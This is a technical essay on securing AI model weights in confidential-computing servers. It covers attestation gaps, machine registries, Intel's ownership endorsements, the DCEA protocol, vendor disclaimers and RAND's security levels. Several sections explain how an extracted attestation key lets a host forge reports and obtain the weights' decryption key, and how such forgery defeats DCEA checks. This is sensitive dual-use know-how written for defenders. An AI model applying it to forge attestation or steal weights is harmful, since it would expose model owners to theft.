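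The attacker can instead target the guest's private key. In the arrangement AMD describes for SEV-SNP, the owner encrypts the file key so that only this private key can decrypt it. Chuang and colleagues extracted similar private keys from repeated ciphertexts on both vendors' processors. With the guest's private key and a recording of the owner's message, a host can recover the file key and then the weights. A host that has Intel's attestation key can forge a report and ask the owner for the file key, without having to watch the CVM.

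The comparison has exceptions. Before AMD fixed it, Fabricked gave a malicious host direct access to a guest's decrypted memory, so the host could have taken the weights without the key. A tap on an unencrypted NVLink could also collect weights in bulk. But with slow leaks and forged reports, the owner has the most to lose at the processor, which uses the key before the GPU's protections begin.

An owner can revoke a leaked signing key and issue another, but changing the file key after a theft does not protect the copy of the weights that the host has already decrypted.

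## Proving who holds the machine

Intel's and AMD's threat models exclude attackers who put devices on the memory bus. An owner of model weights therefore has to know who can open a server's case before releasing a key to that server, and attestation does not show this.

### What an attestation report leaves out

An attestation report covers the chip, its firmware and the code that started, but not where the machine is or who runs it. Flashbots, which runs TDX services for the Ethereum blockchain, says in its post *Mind the Gap* that a server in a garage produces the same attestation as one in a large cloud data centre.

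An Intel report comes with an identifier for the machine, the Platform Provisioning ID (PPID), which is in the certificate that Intel issues for the machine's attestation key. AMD's processors have a comparable identifier. But these identifiers only distinguish one machine from another, so a relying party needs someone else to say who owns the machine.

Flashbots considers the missing information unimportant when a company rents servers directly from a large cloud provider, because the company has a contract and can go to court. The information matters more when one company runs the CVM and another owns the hardware. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a firm that runs AI models for others on a reputable cloud. The firm knows where its CVMs run, but its customers cannot confirm this cryptographically. An owner who licenses model weights to such a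 firm cannot confirm it either.

### One extracted key and two relying parties

Suppose the firm is dishonest. It buys a TDX server, extracts the attestation key with a device on the memory bus, and from then on answers the weights' owner from an ordinary computer with no TEE. The owner sends a random number and asks for a report. The firm writes one that contains this number, the measurement the owner expects, the newest firmware version and the firm's own public key. It signs the report with the extracted key and attaches Intel's genuine certificate.

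An owner who accepts any genuine chip now makes the usual checks, and all of them succeed. The owner encrypts the file key to the public key in the report, and the firm decrypts it. The guards at the data centre named in the contract can't prevent this, however good they are, because none of its machines are involved.

Let A be the set of machines whose reports a relying party accepts, and K the set of machines whose attestation keys someone has extracted. The relying party is safe from this kind of forgery only while

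A ∩ K = ∅

which means that no machine belongs to both sets. If A contains every genuine chip, an attacker needs just one member of K, and can choose the machine and buy it. Intel can shrink A by revoking the certificate of a compromised machine, but recording a memory bus leaves no trace, so Intel may never learn which certificate to revoke.

A is much smaller if the owner accepts only listed machines. The firm's report now fails, because its certificate identifies the server the firm bought, which is not on the list. The firm cannot substitute a listed identifier, because Intel signed the certificate and the extracted key cannot produce Intel's signature. To succeed, the firm would need the key of a listed machine, so the guards around those machines now make the attack harder.

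The guards are no help if a key leaked before the machine arrived. Elod raised this problem on Intel's user forum in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, noting that someone could take the key from a second-hand processor years before it is installed and use it later. Guards also help less with AMD's Milan processors, because an attacker might extract the signing keys through software without entering the building.

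### Intel's advice and lists of known machines

In its announcement on WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel suggested that server owners can show which machines they control, and so how well protected those machines are, "by identifying which platform certificates they hold during attestation". This only helps once owners publish something that a relying party can check, and the relying party must still decide whether the owner's physical security is good enough.

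*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach et al., 2025) had proposed a way to do this earlier that year. Each cloud provider would publish the identifiers of its machines, and a relying party would check the identifier in the report against that list. The paper argued that this requires no additional trust, because customers already depend on the provider for physical protection. For operators who want privacy, it suggested a zero-knowledge proof that a machine belongs to a cloud, which could avoid revealing the identity of either.

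Google offers such a lookup for TDX. According to Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*, the relying party makes the usual checks, then looks up the certificate's PPID in a public registry. The entry gives the machine's zone and the date Google last provisioned its attestation certificates.

All CVMs on one machine share a PPID, so another tenant's report would pass these checks. Google therefore has the TDX hardware include a further value in the report:

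MR_OWNER = SHA384(instance number, project number, zone)

The relying party computes the same hash for the CVM it expects and compares the two. It has to trust Intel's certificates, Google's registry and the physical security of Google's data centres.

An attacker could try to evade the check by forwarding the owner's request to a genuine CVM at Google and returning that CVM's report as its own. The attacker still can't get the file key if the owner encrypts it to the public key in the report, because only the genuine CVM can decrypt it. But if the owner checks the report and then sends the file key over a connection that isn't tied to it, the attacker could receive the key. The check also fails if someone extracts the attestation key of a listed machine, because they can then forge a report with any MR_OWNER value.

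Flashbots has added Google's check to its verification software, so its users can already tell whether a service runs on one of Google's machines. Flashbots would prefer a method that every hosting company could adopt.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance maintains a server registry that is not tied to one provider. Its *Proof of Cloud Website* describes the registry as signed and covering servers with Intel TDX or AMD SEV. According to iExec's *Proof of Cloud*, several independent members must approve each machine, and the record ties the machine to a location. A relying party then trusts these members instead of a cloud provider's own list, but must still trust whoever guards the building. The registry started small. In December 2025, the alliance member zkVerify (2025) reported on a round of checks and said that a sixth machine would follow within weeks.

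### Platform Ownership Endorsement

Intel's own proposal is the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), a signed statement that a specific Intel machine belongs to a named owner. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), all of Intel, define its format in a July 2026 draft, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*. They acknowledge that attestation alone cannot show whether a machine belongs to the cloud provider that claims to run it.

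The scheme uses two identifiers. The Processor Registration ID is permanent. The Platform Instance Identity (PIID) belongs to the assembled server, which generates it at first boot and replaces it after a factory reset. Flashbots describes the process as follows:

1. The cloud provider records the permanent identifiers of the processors it buys.
2. The provider installs a server, which generates its PIID. Intel signs a manifest that lists the processors in the server with that PIID.
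3. The provider compares the manifest with its inventory and signs an endorsement that links the PIID to the owner's name.
4. The relying party finds the PIID in the attestation evidence, checks that a valid endorsement exists for it, and reads the owner's name.

A valid endorsement proves that its signer attributed the machine to the owner it names, but not where the machine is now. The relying party must trust the signer and obtain the signer's root certificate separately. The signer may be a different company from the owner, such as a contractor that sets up servers, so Bronk and colleagues recommend that verification software show both names. A relying party that looked only at the owner's name might accept a statement from a company it has no reason to trust.

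Checking the PIID stops an attacker with a server in a basement, as Google's registry does, because no cloud provider has endorsed the PIID in that server's certificate. Because the PIID can be replaced, it should also help with second-hand processors. If a factory reset gives the machine a new attestation key along with a new PIID, a key stolen before the reset will match only the old PIID. A list of permanent identifiers cannot distinguish the stolen key from the new one.

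POE has no way to revoke a single endorsement, so each one normally remains valid until it expires. Intel's software sets a default lifetime of five years, although Bronk and colleagues advise shorter periods. The signer can revoke the certificate behind an endorsement, but this cancels every endorsement that depends on that certificate. With an online registry such as Google's, the provider could remove a single entry as soon as it discovered a problem.

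Intel has released open-source tools for creating and checking endorsements. According to Benny_Intel's announcement on Intel's forum, *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, the first version of the creation tool only extracted identifiers. The July draft describes a version that also signs. Flashbots knew of no concrete timetable for deployment. The tools show that a provider could issue endorsements, but not that any large provider does.

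### Two roots of trust

Rezabek and colleagues designed a more demanding protocol, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). It has two roots of trust. One is the chip maker's certificate for the processor, and the other is the cloud provider's certificate for the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records which software started and signs that record. Because the certificates cover different components, the protocol has to show that both components are in the same server.

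For a server that a customer rents whole and runs with its own hypervisor, the protocol has four steps:

1. The server starts through Intel's Trusted Execution Technology, and the TPM records hashes of the firmware and the host's software.
2. The TPM creates a signing key that works only while those hashes have approved values. The provider's certificate shows that the TPM is one of its own.
3. The CVM puts the hash of the matching public key into its attestation report.
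4. The relying party sends fresh random numbers and receives the CVM's report and a record signed by the TPM. It checks both signatures, the random numbers and the key's hash. It also checks that the two records of the guest's software agree.

DCEA therefore provides evidence about both the hypervisor and the machine's owner, whereas POE covers only the owner. Rezabek and colleagues also describe a version for ordinary cloud CVMs, in which the provider runs the hypervisor and a software TPM. The relying party then has to trust the provider to record the start-up correctly.

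The protocol is meant to stop an attacker who runs the CVM on a private server and forwards requests to the TPM of a rented cloud server. Flashbots says this should fail because the key hash in the private CVM's report does not match the key on the cloud server, and the TPM will not use its key under unapproved software. Flashbots adds that a time limit can expose the delay from forwarding requests over a long distance. Rezabek and colleagues give a mathematical proof that the protocol holds against malicious host software.

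But Flashbots assumes that the processor's evidence is trustworthy, and an extracted key breaks that assumption. An attacker could rent a cloud server, start the approved software there and obtain a genuine record from its TPM. With a key extracted from another machine, the attacker could forge a CVM report that contains the right key hash, random number and software measurements, but also the attacker's own encryption key. Every check in step 4 would succeed. Preventing this would require the TPM's record to cover the CVM's encryption key as well, or the relying party to look up the processor on a list. DCEA is therefore safer alongside such a list than in place of one.

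### Availability in 2026

| Remedy | Intel | AMD | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of identifiers | In use at Google for TDX; also in the alliance's registry | In the alliance's registry | None |
| POE | Draft format and software tools | None, though AMD could copy the design | None |
| DCEA | Prototype on Google Cloud | SEV-SNP lacks the necessary registers | None |

DCEA compares the TPM's record with the TDX registers that record software loaded after launch. SEV-SNP has no equivalent registers, but Flashbots suggests that AMD guests could approximate the missing record by including further hashes in the command line that starts the guest. DCEA also requires cloud providers to give customers access to the TPM, and many do not.

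AMD customers can get some of this information from their provider's own services. Google Cloud attests SEV machines through a virtual TPM, whose certificates name the project and the instance. Azure issues its own attestation tokens. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) points out that a relying party has to learn each provider's format separately, and that these services do not cover servers that a customer rents whole.

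NVIDIA describes GPU attestation as proof that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic firmware, but this does not show who holds the GPU. All three remedies identify the server's processor, not the GPU. A list of processors still makes it harder to pass off a borrowed GPU report, because doing so requires a forged processor report.

### An insider at the listed operator

None of these remedies stops a listed operator from opening its own servers. If an employee puts an interposer in a listed machine, the machine keeps its identifier and endorsement. DCEA might expose the modified operating system that TEE.fail used, but the employee could extract the key first and then restart the server with approved software.

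Rezabek and colleagues rely on the provider's self-interest, arguing that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain from attacking its own servers. This argument is plausible for a company with many customers and ordinary data, but less convincing when one set of model weights is extremely valuable. It also does not apply to an employee acting alone or a government that can compel the company to cooperate. Flashbots accepts that a malicious provider could mount a physical attack if the incentives were high enough.

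If someone steals an endorsed server and does not reset it, the server keeps its PIID and can pass as a cloud machine until the endorsement expires or the provider acts. A server handed over by a dishonest operator could pass in the same way. The operator may not control every stage, since one company may assemble the hardware, another manage the software and a third rent out the service.

Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach expect a lasting solution to require new kinds of TEE that depend less on any one company. These could, for example, derive root keys from tiny physical differences between chips. They contrast this with Apple, which controls its cloud servers from manufacture to operation. Apple's approach leaves fewer companies to trust, but outsiders cannot independently verify the result.

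## Reading a vendor statement before trusting it with model weights

An owner of model weights who knows which company holds a server still has to work out which attacks the chips resist and which ones that company's guards must stop. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA spread this information across white papers, bulletins and release notes, and some of their wording is easy to misread.

### Six questions, in order

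1. Which processor generation, operating mode and document version does the statement cover? Intel recommends its cryptographic integrity mode against Battering RAM, but owners of third-generation Xeons cannot switch it on. NVIDIA has issued three editions of its white paper, in July 2023, February 2024 and August 2025. The latest adds Blackwell, yet Nertney and Mandakolathur still introduce the section on threats as a description of the H100, a Hopper GPU. A Blackwell customer should ask NVIDIA whether each protection carries over.

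2. Does the vendor promise confidentiality, integrity or freshness? Someone who only wants to keep weights secret needs all three. BadRAM used a failure of freshness to forge attestation, and an owner who believed such a report would send the file key to the attacker.

3. Does the promise cover a running machine, or only one that is switched off? AMD's claim about cold boot helps if a thief carries memory modules away. It offers nothing against a device on the memory bus of a server that is answering requests, and a server that hosts a model does that all day.

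4. Who defines words such as "basic" and "sophisticated"? NVIDIA promises protection against basic physical attacks and excludes sophisticated ones without drawing the line, so it can choose the word after researchers publish an attack. An owner should ask for a definition in terms of equipment, skill and hours of access. Until NVIDIA provides one, the safe reading is that the promise covers only the examples in the white paper, and only on hardware that NVIDIA controls.

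5. Did the vendor repair the flaw, exclude it or assign it to developers? A repair gives the owner a version number to require at attestation. An assignment creates work for whoever writes the software in the CVM. An exclusion means that protection has to come from somewhere else. In its bulletin on quality-of-service features, AMD gives two of these answers at once, calling the attacks out of scope and then recommending constant-time algorithms. Following that advice protects the code that handles the key, but it doesn't bring the attack back into scope.

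6. What does the disclaimer take back?

If the answer to the fifth question is an exclusion, the test for narrowing shows whether customers ever had the protection.

### What a disclaimer takes back

In its 2020 white paper, AMD cautions that the protections are goals. The legal text under its bulletins goes further. Below the bulletin on TEE.fail, AMD warns that the information may contain errors, says it has no obligation to correct them, and disclaims liability for the use of the products described. It refers customers to their signed agreement with AMD or to its standard terms of sale. In a similar notice at the end of its white paper, NVIDIA states that nothing in the paper is a warranty of any function and that it may change the paper at any time.

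Despite these notices, a vendor's stated goals are still useful information, and vendors often fix a failure to meet one, as AMD did after RMPocalypse. But an owner who loses a model because a design fell short should not expect a white paper to support a claim for damages. A tenant usually has a contract only with the cloud provider, not with the chip maker. The tenant can ask the provider to write the protections that matter into that contract, and should keep a dated copy of every vendor document it relied on.

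Product pages leave out more than white papers do. NVIDIA's confidential computing page offers "the assurance that data and models remain secure, compliant, and uncompromised", but doesn't mention the physical attacks that its white paper excludes. Summaries by outsiders can be more misleading. *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of RAND's guide to AI security, repeats a company's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". The same page lists SGX, TDX and SEV as ready-made products. Intel and AMD exclude most attacks by someone with physical access to a running server, so a reader who relied on the guide would wrongly think the two companies claim to protect against them.

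### Attacks that vulnerability tracking misses

Most companies track vulnerabilities by CVE identifier. A scanner lists the products and versions on their machines, finds the matching CVE entries and ranks them by severity. Once the security team installs the updates, the entries come off the list.

An attack without a CVE identifier never enters this process. Intel issued none for WireTap and Battering RAM, and AMD's bulletins on TEE.fail and the quality-of-service features contain none. The low-severity flaw in Intel's TDX single-stepping defence does have one. A company that relied on Intel's CVE entries would learn about the TDX flaw, which an update fixes, but not about the theft of attestation keys.

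*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic on running AI models inside TEEs, advises operators to watch for publicly disclosed vulnerabilities and install patches promptly. This works for flaws that have been fixed, but there is no patch for attacks that a vendor excludes from its threat model. A fully updated machine can still be exposed to them, as the TEE.fail server was while its status was "UpToDate".

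Owners can close part of this gap by reading the vendors' bulletins and keeping their own list of excluded attacks. Each entry should include the affected processors, the access an attacker requires, and the control that replaces the missing protection. Gruss proposes a similar separation in *Every Threat Model is Wrong*, a set of conference slides. He objects to the reply "not part of our threat model" because the attack still works, and would instead divide threats into those a designer aims to defend against and those nobody yet knows how to handle. His division omits threats that a vendor knows how to handle but leaves open because of the overhead, such as replay on the memory bus, which the first version of SGX prevented. An owner should mark such cases separately, because later processors could restore the protection.

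### Attackers by capability

An exclusion matters only if someone with the necessary access wants the weights. The usual scale for such attackers comes from RAND (2024), a report on securing model weights that drew on interviews with 32 experts. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels (SL) by the attackers that a system at each level can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures that bear on a TEE |
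|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights where possible |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | All keys in a key management system; guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Few people with access; sweeps for unauthorized devices |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing; hardware limits on the rate of output |
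| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

The levels are cumulative. RAND presents them as a rough benchmark, not a standard a company can claim to meet. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed most about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Nearly all agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, although RAND judged it not ready for production in mid-2024.

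According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary, RAND also requires that the TEE at SL4 and SL5 include protections against physical attacks, generate and hold the key that encrypts the weights, and run only prespecified, audited and signed code. An owner can meet the code requirement with careful engineering, but the physical protection requirement conflicts with Intel's and AMD's exclusions. A server with TDX or SEV-SNP can therefore contribute to SL4, but it doesn't satisfy RAND's conditions by itself.

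No later document has replaced the whole scale. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends it to the know-how behind AI systems, with five separate levels. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have drafted a more detailed successor to the top level for weights, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. It describes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Their group, the SL5 Task Force, wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Other parts of the scale are also under revision. For a July workshop on AI data centres, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, scheduled talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 draft and a security framework from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards.

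Thiergart and colleagues note in their draft that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks and that Blackwell's memory isolation depends on a TEE in the processor. They ask for accelerators that can block the host's access without help from the processor, encrypt the links between chips, and detect tampering wherever data is unencrypted. These features take years to develop, so they tell AI developers to press chip makers for them while the designs can still change.

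### What AI developers have published

The most detailed public design from an AI developer is in a white paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular). Anthropic gave the security of model weights as one of two main reasons to adopt the approach. The paper sets out principles and a reference design but does not describe a deployed system.

The reference design releases the file key much as AMD describes for SEV-SNP, except that a key management service checks the attestation report on the owner's behalf.

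In their June 2025 paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume a strong attacker who controls everything outside the TEE, including the server's other software, the network and the storage. The model's owner, the user and the cloud provider each treat the other two as possible attackers. But the design also relies on the provider, one of those possible attackers, to guarantee that nobody has compromised the hardware key behind attestation. This problem became more obvious four months later, when the TEE.fail researchers showed that anyone with physical possession of an Intel server can extract its attestation key.

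The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic lists physical access, side channels and theft of attestation keys as "systemic risks", meaning risks that come with the TEE itself. It notes that some of these may be outside the threat model but does not identify which. Its example of a physical attack is cold boot, which AMD claims to resist. A model owner who planned only for cold boot would miss the bus attacks that AMD excludes. The paper also leaves the links between GPUs out of scope, although any model too large for one GPU needs them.

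The paper compares three places for the key management service. A service run by the cloud provider is convenient, but an intruder who takes over the owner's cloud account can edit the access policy and decrypt the weights. A service on the owner's machine avoids this but takes more engineering. The third option puts the service inside the TEE so that the key never leaves it, as RAND asks for at SL4 and SL5. This protects the weights from the owner's staff, but on a server with TDX or SEV-SNP, the key would stay in memory that Intel and AMD do not fully protect from an interposer. Owners who worry more about the data centre than about employees have reason to prefer a service on their own machine.

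Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which only the GPU could obtain the key to the weights file. The processor would pass along ciphertext it could not read, so the weights' security would not depend on a processor TEE that excludes some attacks. Hopper and Blackwell do not work this way, because the CVM has to decrypt the weights before they reach the GPU. Thiergart and colleagues cite Ascend-CC, a research design that leaves the processor out of the trusted components.

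Other developers have disclosed less. NVIDIA says that SpaceXAI works with Dell to protect proprietary weights on Blackwell GPUs at customers' own sites, and that Deepgram does the same for voice models with Fortanix. On its page, NVIDIA does not say which attackers these companies assume. Customers who host the machines have physical access to them for as long as they want, and Intel and AMD exclude that kind of access from their threat models.

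The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, says confidential computing aims to make an attack by the machine's operator economically or logically unviable. For weights, the economics favour the attacker. RAND cites an estimate that training GPT-4 cost $78 million, while the equipment for the TEE.fail attack cost less than $1,000.

### Eight rented Hopper GPUs and three attackers

Suppose a developer serves a 400 GB model from rented eight-GPU Hopper servers in Protected PCIe mode, with TDX or SEV-SNP on the processor. The provider stores the encrypted weights. The developer runs its own key management service, checks the attestation reports from the processor and the GPUs, and then releases the file key.

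| Attacker | Promises that hold | Exclusions that apply | Controls that fill the gap | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder who controls the hypervisor | Host cannot directly read or alter the CVM or GPU memory; encrypted PCIe traffic | Most side channels | Restricted key release; constant-time code for keys; limits on outbound data; newer processors | Leaks from software that nobody has examined |
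| Data-centre technician | Encrypted PCIe traffic; AMD's claim about cold boot | Devices on the memory bus; unencrypted NVLink; opened GPU packages | Tamper evidence; separation of duties; custody; GPUs with encrypted links | A technician who works with an administrator |
| State service | The same promises, for attacks by the same routes | All of the above | Custody in the developer's own facility; purpose-built hardware | No control on rented Hopper servers suffices |

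The vendors built these products to defend against remote intruders. Such an intruder can't physically attack the rented machines, so excluding those attacks doesn't weaken the developer's protection here. The intruder could still forge a report with a key taken from a machine elsewhere, so the key service should accept only listed machines and require ownership endorsements where a provider offers them. It should reject AMD's Milan processors because an attacker can extract their signing secrets with software.

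Side channels remain a risk, and AMD makes developers responsible for defending against them. The most urgent task is to check the code that receives the file key, which is small enough for specialists to examine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server has to load the model, which gives an attacker fewer chances to observe that code. They also suggest logging each use, which would make an unexpected request easier to notice but would not reveal a leak during a legitimate load.

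Limits on outbound data work differently, because they still help after the TEE has failed. If W is the size of the model in bits and B the highest outbound rate in bits per second, stealing it over the network takes at least

t = W ÷ B

seconds. The model in this case has 3.2 × 10¹² bits. Over a 100-gigabit link, it could leave in 32 seconds. Sending text to 1,000 users at 200 bytes a second each requires only 1.6 megabits a second, and at that rate the theft would take about 23 days even if it used the whole allowance.

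The limit has to cover the encrypted file too, because the much smaller key would pass through any usable limit almost immediately. On a rented server, the provider may keep the file in storage shared by many customers, which the limit doesn't cover. The limit also has to be in hardware that the intruder can't reconfigure, so the provider would have to install it. Some of RAND's experts considered this measure extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others expected it to fail and to disrupt legitimate work.

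The technician can reach the board but normally has no administrator rights. TEE.fail needed both physical access and administrator rights, so the best control is to bar administrators from the server hall and not give technicians administrator accounts. One employee with both kinds of access is enough to defeat this control.

Tamper evidence supports this separation. A provider can seal the cases, search for unauthorized devices and require two people for every repair. If anyone opens a server's case, the developer's key service can withhold keys from that server until an inspector has checked it. These measures depend on honest reports from the provider, because neither attestation nor a list of known machines reveals a passive interposer.

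The developer can keep most of the weights off NVLink by loading each GPU's share directly from the CVM. Encrypting the links requires other hardware, either Blackwell with a driver that supports encrypted links across several GPUs or the newer Rubin generation. NVIDIA says that Rubin's rack-scale system protects 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them as one domain. A buyer should ask the six questions about that claim, starting with whether it includes protection against an interposer on the CPUs' memory.

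If the technician and an administrator cooperate, or the provider itself wants the weights, no control the developer runs on these servers is enough. The attackers then have the physical and administrator access that TEE.fail needed, and they can falsely report that nobody has opened the case. The developer's only remaining options are to use a different provider or host the weights in its own building.

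A state intelligence service can break in remotely, recruit the technician, interfere with hardware before delivery, use the law to compel the provider, or combine these routes. RAND warns that weights are much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. The vendors' promises cover only the remote attack, and the state can choose another route.

No control on rented Hopper servers is enough to stop this attacker. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not achievable at the time, and that ordinary products could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Thiergart and colleagues would keep the weights in a single facility on a network with no outside connections, with shielded racks, capped outbound traffic and two-person access, but they leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without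 government help. A service that answers the public over the internet from someone else's building cannot follow that design. Developers should therefore not put a model that would be a top-priority target for states on such servers, but can offer a less capable model there instead.
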